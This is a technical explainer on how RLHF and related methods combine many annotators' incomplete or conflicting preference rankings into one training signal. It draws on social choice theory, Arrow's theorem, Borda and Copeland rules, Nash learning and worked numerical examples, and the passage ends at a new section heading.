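# Aggregating many annotators' incomplete value orderings into one training signal

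## What are annotators' orderings, and why are they incomplete?

Preference aggregation combines several people's rankings into one ranking or one choice. Scholars have studied it since the eighteenth century, first as the theory of voting and later as social choice theory. AI developers now do it too, often unintentionally. They pay annotators to compare a model's outputs and train the model on the answers, or they write down principles for the model to follow. Annotators disagree, and many leave some pairs of outputs unranked, because nobody asked them or because they could not tell which was better. The trained model still favors some outputs over others, so some rule has turned many incomplete rankings into one.

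### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time. An agent acted according to its policy, the network that chooses its next action. A person compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better clip in each pair, typically within three to five seconds. A second network, the reward model, learned to score clips in line with the person's choices, while a standard learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn high scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model's scores replaced human feedback for the rest.

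The steps are the same for language models, except that annotators compare texts. They see a prompt and two responses and pick one. Developers then turn a language model into a reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they often do this by adding a small final layer that outputs one number per response. The policy is the language model, and reinforcement learning trains it to produce responses with high reward. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

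What connects choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that each response x has a reward r(x), and that the chance of a person preferring x to y is a logistic function of the difference:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points estimates one player's chance of beating the other. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between rewards.

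Because the formula gives probabilities, it can represent a person whose answers to the same comparison vary, but not a pair with no ranking. A reward model assigns each response a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The model therefore ranks every pair of responses, including pairs that no annotator ranked.

### What a constitution does, and why there is one signal

A constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train or judge an AI model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the original 2022 procedure. The model answers a prompt, software selects a principle from the constitution, and the model revises its answer to fit. After several rounds, the last version becomes a training example. A later stage still relies on comparisons, but another language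 model makes them. It reads a prompt, some of the principles and two responses, and the probability it gives to each response becomes training data for a reward model.

Anthropic has since found more uses for the text. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for its Claude models and wrote that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic researchers also found that training a model on documents about the constitution, or on stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved its alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic says one goal of the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was for the model to behave in line with the constitution's values.

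People disagree about principles as well as outputs, but a constitution has only one wording. Conitzer and colleagues quote the researchers who wrote the 2022 version as admitting that they put it together "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

A developer could partly avoid the problem by fitting a separate model to each person. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found that adapting safety models to individual annotators made them significantly better at predicting those annotators' judgments of harm. But many disputes about AI concern what other people receive. Someone who thinks that no model should explain bomb-making gets little from a personal copy that refuses to. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, uses this example and calls such preferences "nosy". On these questions people have to share the model's behaviour, so training needs one signal.

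Developers mostly get the training signal by pooling all annotators' comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume everyone's choices reflect a single true reward function, apart from some noise. They consider pooling a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation" when annotators really differ.

### Orderings with and without gaps

An annotator's ranking of a set of options can be described by the relation "at least as good as". The relation is reflexive if every option is at least as good as itself. It is transitive if x ≥ y and y ≥ z together always imply x ≥ z, where ≥ stands for "at least as good as". A ranking with both properties is a quasi-ordering. If the annotator also ranks every pair, with ties allowed, the ranking is complete, and most writers simply call it an ordering. Eisermann (2018) drops the completeness requirement in *Arrovian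 Juntas*, a mathematical classification of voting systems, and notes that two different options then stand in exactly one of four relations: the first is better, the second is better, the annotator is indifferent (each is at least as good as the other), or the two are incomparable (neither is at least as good as the other).

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, since in both cases the annotator declines to pick. Slightly improving one option can distinguish them. Suppose a user has just received a serious diagnosis and asks what to expect. Response x gives the survival figures plainly, while response y is gentle and leaves the figures to the doctor. An annotator reads both and ranks neither above the other. Now suppose a small mistake in x, such as an outdated helpline number, is corrected to produce x+. The annotator prefers x+ to x. If x and y were equally good, the annotator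 would also have to prefer x+ to y, because anything better than x is better than anything equal to x. But many people who could not choose between x and y would still be unable to choose between x+ and y, because correcting the number does not help them weigh candour against comfort. These people therefore find x and y incomparable rather than equally good.

In formal terms, Eisermann notes, indifference is transitive but incomparability need not be. Here y is incomparable with both x and x+, even though x and x+ are comparable with each other. An annotator who is merely unsure, and thinks either response might turn out to be much better, will also stay undecided after a small improvement. So the test can rule out indifference, but it can't prove that the annotator is torn between values.

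Annotation forms often fail to separate responses that are equally good from responses that the annotator cannot compare. Christiano and colleagues separated the two by counting "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and leaving out pairs that annotators said they could not compare. By contrast, the standard labels that *RENEW* (2026) lists are 0, 1 and 0.5, where 0.5 means equal preference. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a human check on 150 pairs of responses offered A, B and Tie. An annotator who finds two responses incomparable must still choose one of these, and Tie is the closest option. An audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) added a fourth choice, "Both bad / cannot judge", but that label also covers pairs where both answers are plainly wrong.

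Recording incomparability as a tie can make a model predict preferences that the annotator never expressed. Suppose we fit the Bradley-Terry model to three labels from the annotator above: x+ over x, a tie between x+ and y, and a tie between x and y. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.76 for x+, 0 for y and −0.76 for x. The fitted model then predicts a 68% chance that the annotator prefers x+ to y, and the same chance that the annotator prefers y to x.

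### Where gaps come from

A gap is any pair for which an annotator's data contain no ranking. The reason the ranking is missing determines whether anything could fill the gap.

Often a comparison is missing because the annotator never saw the pair. Four responses make 6 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so nobody compares them all. Christiano and colleagues had several reward models predict the human choice for a large sample of pairs, then showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. A comparison missing for this reason gives no information about the annotator's values. Transitivity can sometimes fill it in, since an annotator who has ranked x over y and y over z is committed to x over z.

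In other cases the annotator saw the pair but was unsure how to order it. For example, one of two pieces of medical advice may be better, but the annotator lacks the knowledge or time to tell which. A reference answer or an expert could supply the missing comparison.

More facts would not help the annotator who is torn between candour and comfort. The two responses serve values that this person cannot weigh against each other, so they are incomparable in the full sense. Eisermann uses the term more broadly, for any comparison that the available information leaves undecided, which also covers the unsure annotator. Theorems about quasi-orderings therefore apply to both annotators, but a developer ought to gather more information only for the unsure one.

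Finally, the annotator may have no settled view at all. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. It seldom shows up as a missing answer, because people tend to answer the questions they are asked. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same respondents were asked the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Later survey researchers found that adding a "don't know" option changes the results substantially. A preference dataset may thus contain an arbitrary ranking where the annotator has no preference.

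### Answers without a preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in each of two existing datasets, more than 5% of annotators scored closely similar items at least 15 points apart. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In the second, a benchmark by Li and colleagues called PluriHarms, 100 annotators each rated all 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

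Some PRISM annotators scored the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once. The researchers collected the 44 cases in which the scores differed by 15 points or more (the average difference was 35) and sorted them by hand. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, such as one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello". Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one annotator gave a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have read it once as balanced and once as evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes about the task, and one like a real opinion that had not yet settled. The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings, and it depends on the researchers' plausible judgment that nobody has a real view about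 a greeting.

PluriHarms studied rewording with three pairs of prompts, each making the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 judgments on these pairs, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a near-identical one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain these gaps, because the annotators had passed attention checks and had rated the clear-cut prompts sensibly. However, three pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

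The study's most quoted result is about the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. For each annotator and each theme of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the person's ratings. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The researchers then repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and labelled each prompt by majority, with 50 as the cut-off for harm.

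According to the counts in the appendix, filtering out the less consistent annotators changes the majority label for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. The abstract reports 18.6%. That figure probably also includes the 11 prompts that change label under the opposite filter, which keeps only the less consistent annotators, because the two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The 11% figure is therefore safer to use for the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

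Even that number may not apply to ordinary data. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, with 64% of the target distribution in the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale, and majorities on borderline prompts flip easily. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. Prompts within a theme differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones can also get a high ratio. The filter may therefore remove some people who drew finer distinctions than those it keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

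The result shows that dropping annotators to improve quality is also a choice about whose orderings count, and in this dataset it favours the stricter raters. Asking some questions twice is a milder measure. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Repetition exposes random answers, but it does not distinguish a non-attitude from a preference formed on the spot.

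### Five annotators and four responses

A small dataset makes it possible to compare rules for combining orderings. Five annotators judge four responses, a, b, c and d, to the same prompt. All five put d last.

| Annotator | Ordering of a, b and c | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a over b over c | none |
| 2 | b over c over a | none |
| 3 | c over a over b | none |
| 4 | a over b | c against a, c against b |
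| 5 | b over c | a against b, a against c |

Annotators 4 and 5 have considered every pair, and their gaps are pairs they find incomparable. Like the person with the two replies about a diagnosis, annotator 4 judges a better than b and finds c incomparable with both. Indifference could not produce this pattern, because if c were equal to both a and b, then a and b would be equal to each other. In a file of recorded choices, however, these gaps would look the same as pairs the annotators had never seen.

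Counting heads pair by pair gives this:

| Claim | Annotators for | Annotators against | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| b over c | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c over a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a, b or c over d | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Among the annotators who rank each pair, more put a over b than the reverse, more put b over c, and more put c over a. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, and none of the three responses is best. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 produce this cycle by themselves, with no gaps in their orderings. This is the classic paradox of voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

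### Arrow's theorem

A natural reaction is to look for a cleverer rule than counting heads. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, proved that the search has to fail if one asks for certain modest-looking things all at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in what is now their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual orderings.
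- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking must always follow.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of a pair depends only on how individuals rank that pair.

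With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Pairwise majority voting breaks only the second condition, as the circle among a, b and c illustrates. A reward model always satisfies that condition, because ranking options by numerical score cannot produce a circle. Preference training must therefore break another condition, and it breaks independence, at least insofar as it works like a Borda count, which scores each option by its average rate of wins against the others.

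One could instead reject one of Arrow's conditions. Unrestricted domain seems the easiest to reject, since real people do not hold every conceivable combination of preferences. Arrow imposed it because one has to choose the rule before learning what people prefer, as a developer does when designing a training pipeline before collecting annotations. He also let the rule use only rankings, and not how strongly people feel, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's.

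Arrow's theorem also assumes that each individual's ranking is complete. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 meet this assumption, but 4 and 5 do not. Later economists and mathematicians developed versions of the theorem for incomplete rankings.

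## What does standard preference training do with disagreement?

Under simple conditions, a reward model fitted to all annotators' pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average win rate.

### Why fitted rewards follow Borda count

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The proof covers one prompt and a fixed set of responses. It assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each response x any reward r(x). P(x over z) is the share of comparisons between x and z that x won. The model predicts this share as σ(r(x) − r(z)), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

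Training reduces a loss, which is larger the less probable the model finds the recorded choices. When r(x) rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

sum over z of [σ(r(x) − r(z)) − P(x over z)]

This is x's predicted wins minus its actual wins. Training lowers r(x) while the sum is positive and raises it while the sum is negative, so the rewards settle only when the sum is zero for every response. At that point

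average over z of P(x over z) = average over z of σ(r(x) − r(z))

The left side is x's Borda score. The right side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, as long as comparing a response with itself counts as a tie. So a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF and pointed out that it holds for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and a single annotator's changing standards.

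Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose three of five annotators rank x over y over z, and the other two rank y over z over x. The majority's favourite, x, beats each rival by three to two, for an average win rate of 60%. But y loses to x by the same margin and beats z every time, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. Critics have long complained that Borda count favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

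### The five annotators' rewards

The five annotators left four pairs unranked. Developers commonly either drop such pairs or record each one as half a win for both responses.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins among a, b and c, gaps dropped | 4 of 7 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Fitted reward | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Wins among a, b and c, gaps as half-wins | 5.5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4.5 of 10 |
| Fitted reward | 0.13 | 0 | −0.13 |

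Both methods rank a first, b second and c third. When gaps in the annotators' rankings are dropped, the model predicts a 60% chance that an annotator prefers a to c, even though two of the three annotators who ranked that pair preferred c. The majorities form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. Rewards can't reproduce a cycle, so the fitted model reverses the weakest of the three majorities, the one for c over a.

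The rewards don't show whether the annotators' preferences form a cycle or leave some pairs unranked. The same rewards would fit one slightly inconsistent annotator who picks a over b 55% of the time, b over c 55% of the time and a over c 60% of the time. They could also come from annotators who ranked every pair. To find the cycle or the gaps, a developer has to go back to the comparisons.

Small differences in reward can still have large effects. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, reinforcement learning multiplies the original model's probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If a's reward is 0.40 higher than c's, training at β = 10 multiplies the ratio of a's probability to c's by more than fifty.

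Response d never wins, so the loss keeps falling as its reward heads towards minus infinity, and no finite value is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues get a finite answer by adding a small penalty on rewards far from zero. Stopping training early has a similar effect. d's exact reward then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, because the annotators only said that d was worst, not by how much.

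### When the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

The proof assumes that all pairs are sampled equally often. Suppose gaps again count as half-wins, but the developer collects extra comparisons of a and c, which annotators answer in the same proportions as before. If this pair is compared twice as often as each of the others, all three rewards become equal. If it is compared ten times as often, the rewards are about 0.15 for c, 0 for b and −0.15 for a, which reverses the ranking even though no annotator changed their mind. Christiano and colleagues sampled unevenly by design, choosing the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most.

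Sampling all pairs equally often doesn't remove the dependence on which responses the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a reworded copy of c that every annotator treats exactly like c. Among the four responses other than d, a now wins 50% of its comparisons, b wins 57%, and c and its copy win 47% each. Response b overtakes a because it does well against c and is now also compared with c's copy. This is how Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Halpern and colleagues think the problem arises especially naturally with language models, which can produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

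### Overruling everyone at once

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes rewards from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version of this setup, which it calls linear social choice. It represents each response as a list of numbers, and each annotator ranks responses by a personal weighted sum of those numbers. The reward model has to use a single weighted sum for everyone. This resembles training only the final layer of a language model while its internal representation stays fixed.

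Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a wide range of other convex losses, can fail two standards. The first is Pareto optimality (Arrow's weak Pareto condition), which requires the rewards to respect unanimous preferences. Every standard voting method meets this standard when it can output any ranking. The second is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to produce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that the model can produce.

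For example, suppose three responses have features u = (2, 1), v = (1, 1) and w = (0, 0). Two thirds of annotators rank u over v over w, and the rest rank them in reverse. The best fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of zero, because the best fit spaces the three responses evenly and the first feature alone does that.

Now put a near-copy next to each response, and let w's copy be w′ = (−0.01, 0.005). The majority weighs the second feature three times as heavily as the first, so it prefers w′ to w. The minority cares only about having less of the first feature, so it also prefers w′. But the fitted weights hardly move when the copies are this close, and they give w′ a slightly lower reward than w. The model has reversed a unanimous preference. (The published proof uses a wrong value at this step, which Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability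 of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say can be corrected. The weights here avoid the error.)

The reversed preference in this construction is between two almost identical responses, so the reversal matters little. The theorem shows that such reversals can happen, but not how large or common they are in real models.

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, or small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. The polynomial counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises, for example 8 for quadratics and 14 for cubics.

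They also explain the failure more intuitively. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward difference in either direction increases the training loss, because it gives some annotators' choices a low probability. Disagreement therefore limits the total size of the weights. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have the most influence on how that total is divided among the weights. A rare comparison between similar responses can have too little influence for the model to learn it, even if everyone agrees on it.

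Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if the compared pairs differ equally often and by equal amounts in every direction of feature space, given some further assumptions. Majority consistency can still fail. Real datasets won't meet these conditions exactly, but developers could reweight comparisons to come closer.

The same paper treats the principles of a constitution as the voters. A violation of unanimity then means that a response gets a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. Unanimity matters more in this setting because three principles will agree on a pair of responses much more often than hundreds of annotators.

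### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

If several annotators label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, every win rate is 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of rivals it beats. Ranking options by that share is Copeland's rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this small change restores majority consistency. In the earlier example with three annotators against two, x now beats both rivals and comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already keep only the majority's choice because they regard the minority's answers as noise.

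Xiao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to datasets with only one label per pair, which they say are the norm. They suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite the negative theorems. However, the guarantee concerns the majority of recorded labels, which for a pair with one label is a single annotator's choice.

Suppose each pair among a, b and c is labeled by one annotator, chosen at random from those of the five who rank that pair. The three labels have a 40% chance of forming a cycle. Otherwise they form a ranking, which the reward model will learn faithfully. The most likely ranking, a over b over c, comes up 19% of the time, and the other five rankings are all possible.

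Labeling each pair by a majority vote of all annotators removes the luck of who does the labeling, but the cycle among a, b and c remains. Each of the three beats d and one other response, so they all get the same reward, just as they would if every annotator had been indifferent among them. Majority labels also discard margins, so a three-to-two vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

Limited features cause problems here too. Ge and colleagues find that majority labels restore majority consistency for linear rewards, but they prove that any linear rule that looks only at majorities will sometimes violate unanimity. Their own rule avoids both failures. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response that wins the most majority comparisons, among those that some set of feature weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This assumes that every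 annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They give each response its own correction to the linear reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both standards, setting aside some majority verdicts when they form a cycle. The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to new ones. A second version of the method therefore also penalises mistakes by the linear part. On Machine Deliberation, a real dataset, this version's linear part violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model.

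### Choosing a loss to get a voting rule

Developers could also choose the voting rule first and then design a loss to match. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses of this kind that work with ordinary gradient-based training. One targets Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For each comparison, let Δ be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss is

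σ(−Δ/τ)

When τ is small, this is close to 0 if the rewards agree with the annotator and close to 1 if they don't, so the total is approximately the number of disagreements. For the five annotators, ranking a over b over c contradicts four of their comparisons among those three responses, and every other order contradicts at least five.

The loss An and colleagues propose for Copeland's rule is less convincing. It gives little extra credit for large reward differences and adds a penalty, with strength λ, to keep rewards finite. They prove that it finds the majority's choice on any single pair, but with several responses it need not give Copeland's ranking. If the penalty is weak and the curve is steep, the loss takes nearly one value for every agreement and another for every disagreement, so it effectively counts disagreements, as Kemeny's rule does. Copeland's rule ties a, b and c, but this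 loss would rank them in that order. Taking majority labels first, as Xiao and colleagues do, is a more reliable way to get Copeland's ranking.

Even if this objection holds, the loss is still part of the voting rule, so developers who change it for technical reasons may also change whose preferences prevail.

### How common are majority cycles?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a set of rewards can match the majority preference on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur.

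With three annotators and three responses, there are 216 combinations of strict rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. For larger populations, Liu and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing people among the six possible rankings, and about 6% of these divisions produced a cycle.

Cycles become much more likely as the number of responses grows. With n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

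1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. So it approaches certainty exponentially fast.

This result rests on strong assumptions. Every annotator has a complete, strict ranking, with no gaps, drawn independently of the others. In the basic version all rankings are equally likely, so annotators share no tendency to prefer better responses. A more general version gives each response a weight and builds rankings by drawing responses from the top down, with heavier ones more likely to come early. But the weights must stay within fixed limits. If the largest is ten times the smallest, the best response beats the worst only 91% of the time, which doesn't fit a response like d that everyone puts last.

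As responses multiply within those limits, many become nearly equal in appeal, and cycles form easily among them. One cycle anywhere is enough for the theorem, even if it involves only poor responses that the trained model would never give. The theorem also leaves the constants unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how likely a cycle is among, say, ten real responses. It is good evidence that large sets of comparable responses contain cycles somewhere, but weaker evidence that cycles often affect which response comes first.

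### Do better features help?

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, connect cycles to the features a reward model uses. They compare the model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true preference rate for every pair, and split the difference exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses people judge differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single set of rewards could reproduce, even with perfect features.

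Rewards can match the preference rates exactly only if the reward difference for each pair equals the log-odds of the first response winning. Reward differences around any cycle of responses add up to zero, so the log-odds must too. For the five annotators, with gaps dropped, the odds are 3 to 1 for a over b, 3 to 1 for b over c and 2 to 1 for c over a. These log-odds add up to about 2.9, so no rewards can match all three rates.

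Dong and colleagues argue that richer features reduce the embedding loss but raise the agreement cost, because they separate responses that the model previously lumped together, which exposes more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

This is not a general argument for crude features, which can make disagreement harder to notice. In the paper's three-response example, a crude representation hides the cycle and a finer one reveals it, but the lowest achievable total loss is the same for both. More generally, adding finer features can't worsen the best achievable fit when rewards are otherwise unrestricted, because a model can always leave them unused. If the total loss rises, something else must be the cause, such as limited data or the bounds that the paper's theorem places on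 rewards.

### How much welfare can be lost?

Besides majority and unanimity, another standard is how well off training makes people on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the trained policy achieves. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A large β here means that choices follow utilities closely.

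Comparisons show strength of preference only indirectly, through how consistently people choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value other content 0.1 more, while the remaining 20% value the grant information 0.9 more. On average, users value the grant information 0.1 more. But at β = 10, the other content wins about 58% of comparisons, so preference training favours it.

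Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. So at β = 10, every method has some population for which it achieves only about a fifth of the best possible average. Borda count is worse, with a distortion of at least about β and at most on the order of β².

Developers usually also keep the trained policy close to the original model, and under that constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Uneven sampling matters here too, because the distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in each comparison are chosen together instead of independently.

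These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. Measuring distortion also requires adding one person's utility to another's, which Arrow rejected. Someone who shares his doubts has less reason to worry about distortion, but also cannot say that the Pell Grant outcome is worse on average.

### Nash learning: dropping the reward

Rewards can't represent cyclic preferences, so a developer could train without rewards. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to compare two responses and predict how likely people are to prefer the first. These predictions can form cycles. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to produce the response that people would prefer. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Leaving aside the constraint to stay close to the original model, this is a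 voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984.

For the five annotators, with gaps dropped, the solution gives a with probability 37.5%, b with 25% and c with 37.5%, and never gives d. The cycle now makes the model vary its answer instead of always giving a.

Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, the policy from Nash learning settles on a single response exactly when that response beats every other by a majority. So when such a response exists, Nash learning chooses it, even if the weaker responses form a cycle, while Borda count may choose a different one. Nash learning also has the lowest possible worst-case distortion. Gölz and colleagues show that it stays at about β/2, even with uneven sampling and a constraint to stay close to the original model.

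If 51% of annotators prefer x to y and there are no other options, Nash learning produces a policy that gives x every time, as unregularised RLHF would. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a tiny shift in opinion can therefore reverse the output, and that neither method gives groups influence in proportion to their size. Nash learning's variety comes from cycles in the majority's preferences, so when a majority has a clear favourite, the policy never gives the minority's choice.

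Nash learning can also lower a response's share when that response gains support. If gaps count as half-wins, a gets 40%, b 20% and c 40%. If annotator 5 is then asked again about a and b and picks a, with nothing else in the record changing, a's share falls to 33% and c's rises to 50%. This happens because the change weakens b, which was the main response keeping c's share down. Kim and colleagues list this failure of monotonicity as a drawback of maximal lotteries compared with Borda count.

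One alternative uses the pairwise comparisons to estimate how many people could have each response as their favourite, and gives each favourite some share of the output. The estimate can only be a range, because different populations can produce identical pairwise results. Keeping each person's answers separate would preserve more information. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers who did this could maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, if utilities are linear in known features.

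Dropping the reward still leaves open how to treat gaps. For the same annotator judgments, ignoring gaps gives b a 25% share, and counting them as half-wins gives it 20%.

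## How should gaps be counted, and when does majority rule then work?

In the running example, annotators 2 and 3 prefer c to a, annotator 1 prefers a to c, and annotators 4 and 5 find the two incomparable. A developer could count this as a two-to-one win for c, or as only two annotators in five supporting c over a. Majority rule can't be applied to the pair until someone chooses between these counts.

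### Relative and absolute majority

Relative majority ignores gaps, so one option beats another when more annotators rank it higher than rank it lower. Absolute majority counts gaps against an option, so the annotators who rank it higher must outnumber all the other annotators combined, which takes at least three out of five.

| Claim | For | Against | Gaps | Relative majority | Absolute majority |
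|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| b over c | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| c over a | 2 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |

Both rules rank a, b and c over d. Relative majority also produces the cycle among a, b and c. Absolute majority breaks the cycle, because c over a falls one vote short, but the result is still not a quasi-ordering. The group ranks a over b and b over c, so transitivity requires a over c, but the group leaves a and c unranked.

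Adding a over c would repair the ranking, but it would also impose a ranking that one annotator holds and two reject. A developer who needs only a top response could skip the repair and choose a, the only response that no other beats by an absolute majority. However, a avoids losing to c only because two annotators have gaps.

Whether a gap should count against a proposal depends on why the gap exists. Annotators 4 and 5 considered c and a and declined to put c higher, so it is reasonable to say that c lacks majority support. A gap should not count against c if the annotator never saw the pair. If only three of a hundred annotators see each pair, an absolute majority of the hundred is impossible and the rule ranks nothing. The sensible denominator is the number of annotators who saw the pair, which a developer can use only if the dataset records it.

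Counting conventions make a large difference on real data. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the crowdworkers' majority label with the experts'. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, and when two people disagree, the convention determines their majority label. When every split counted as a tie, as it would under absolute majority, the experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. When a split went to response A if either person had chosen A, and otherwise to response B, the two groups named opposite winners on 29.8% of pairs.

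Jha prefers the 9.2% figure, which counts the same reversals as the 2.5% figure but divides them by only the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally. The six models that wrote the responses kept the same ranking under four of the five conventions Jha tried, because the reversals mostly cancelled out in the averages. A reward model trains on individual labels, so the reversals may still affect it, though Jha did not test this.

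### When absolute majority gives a transitive ranking

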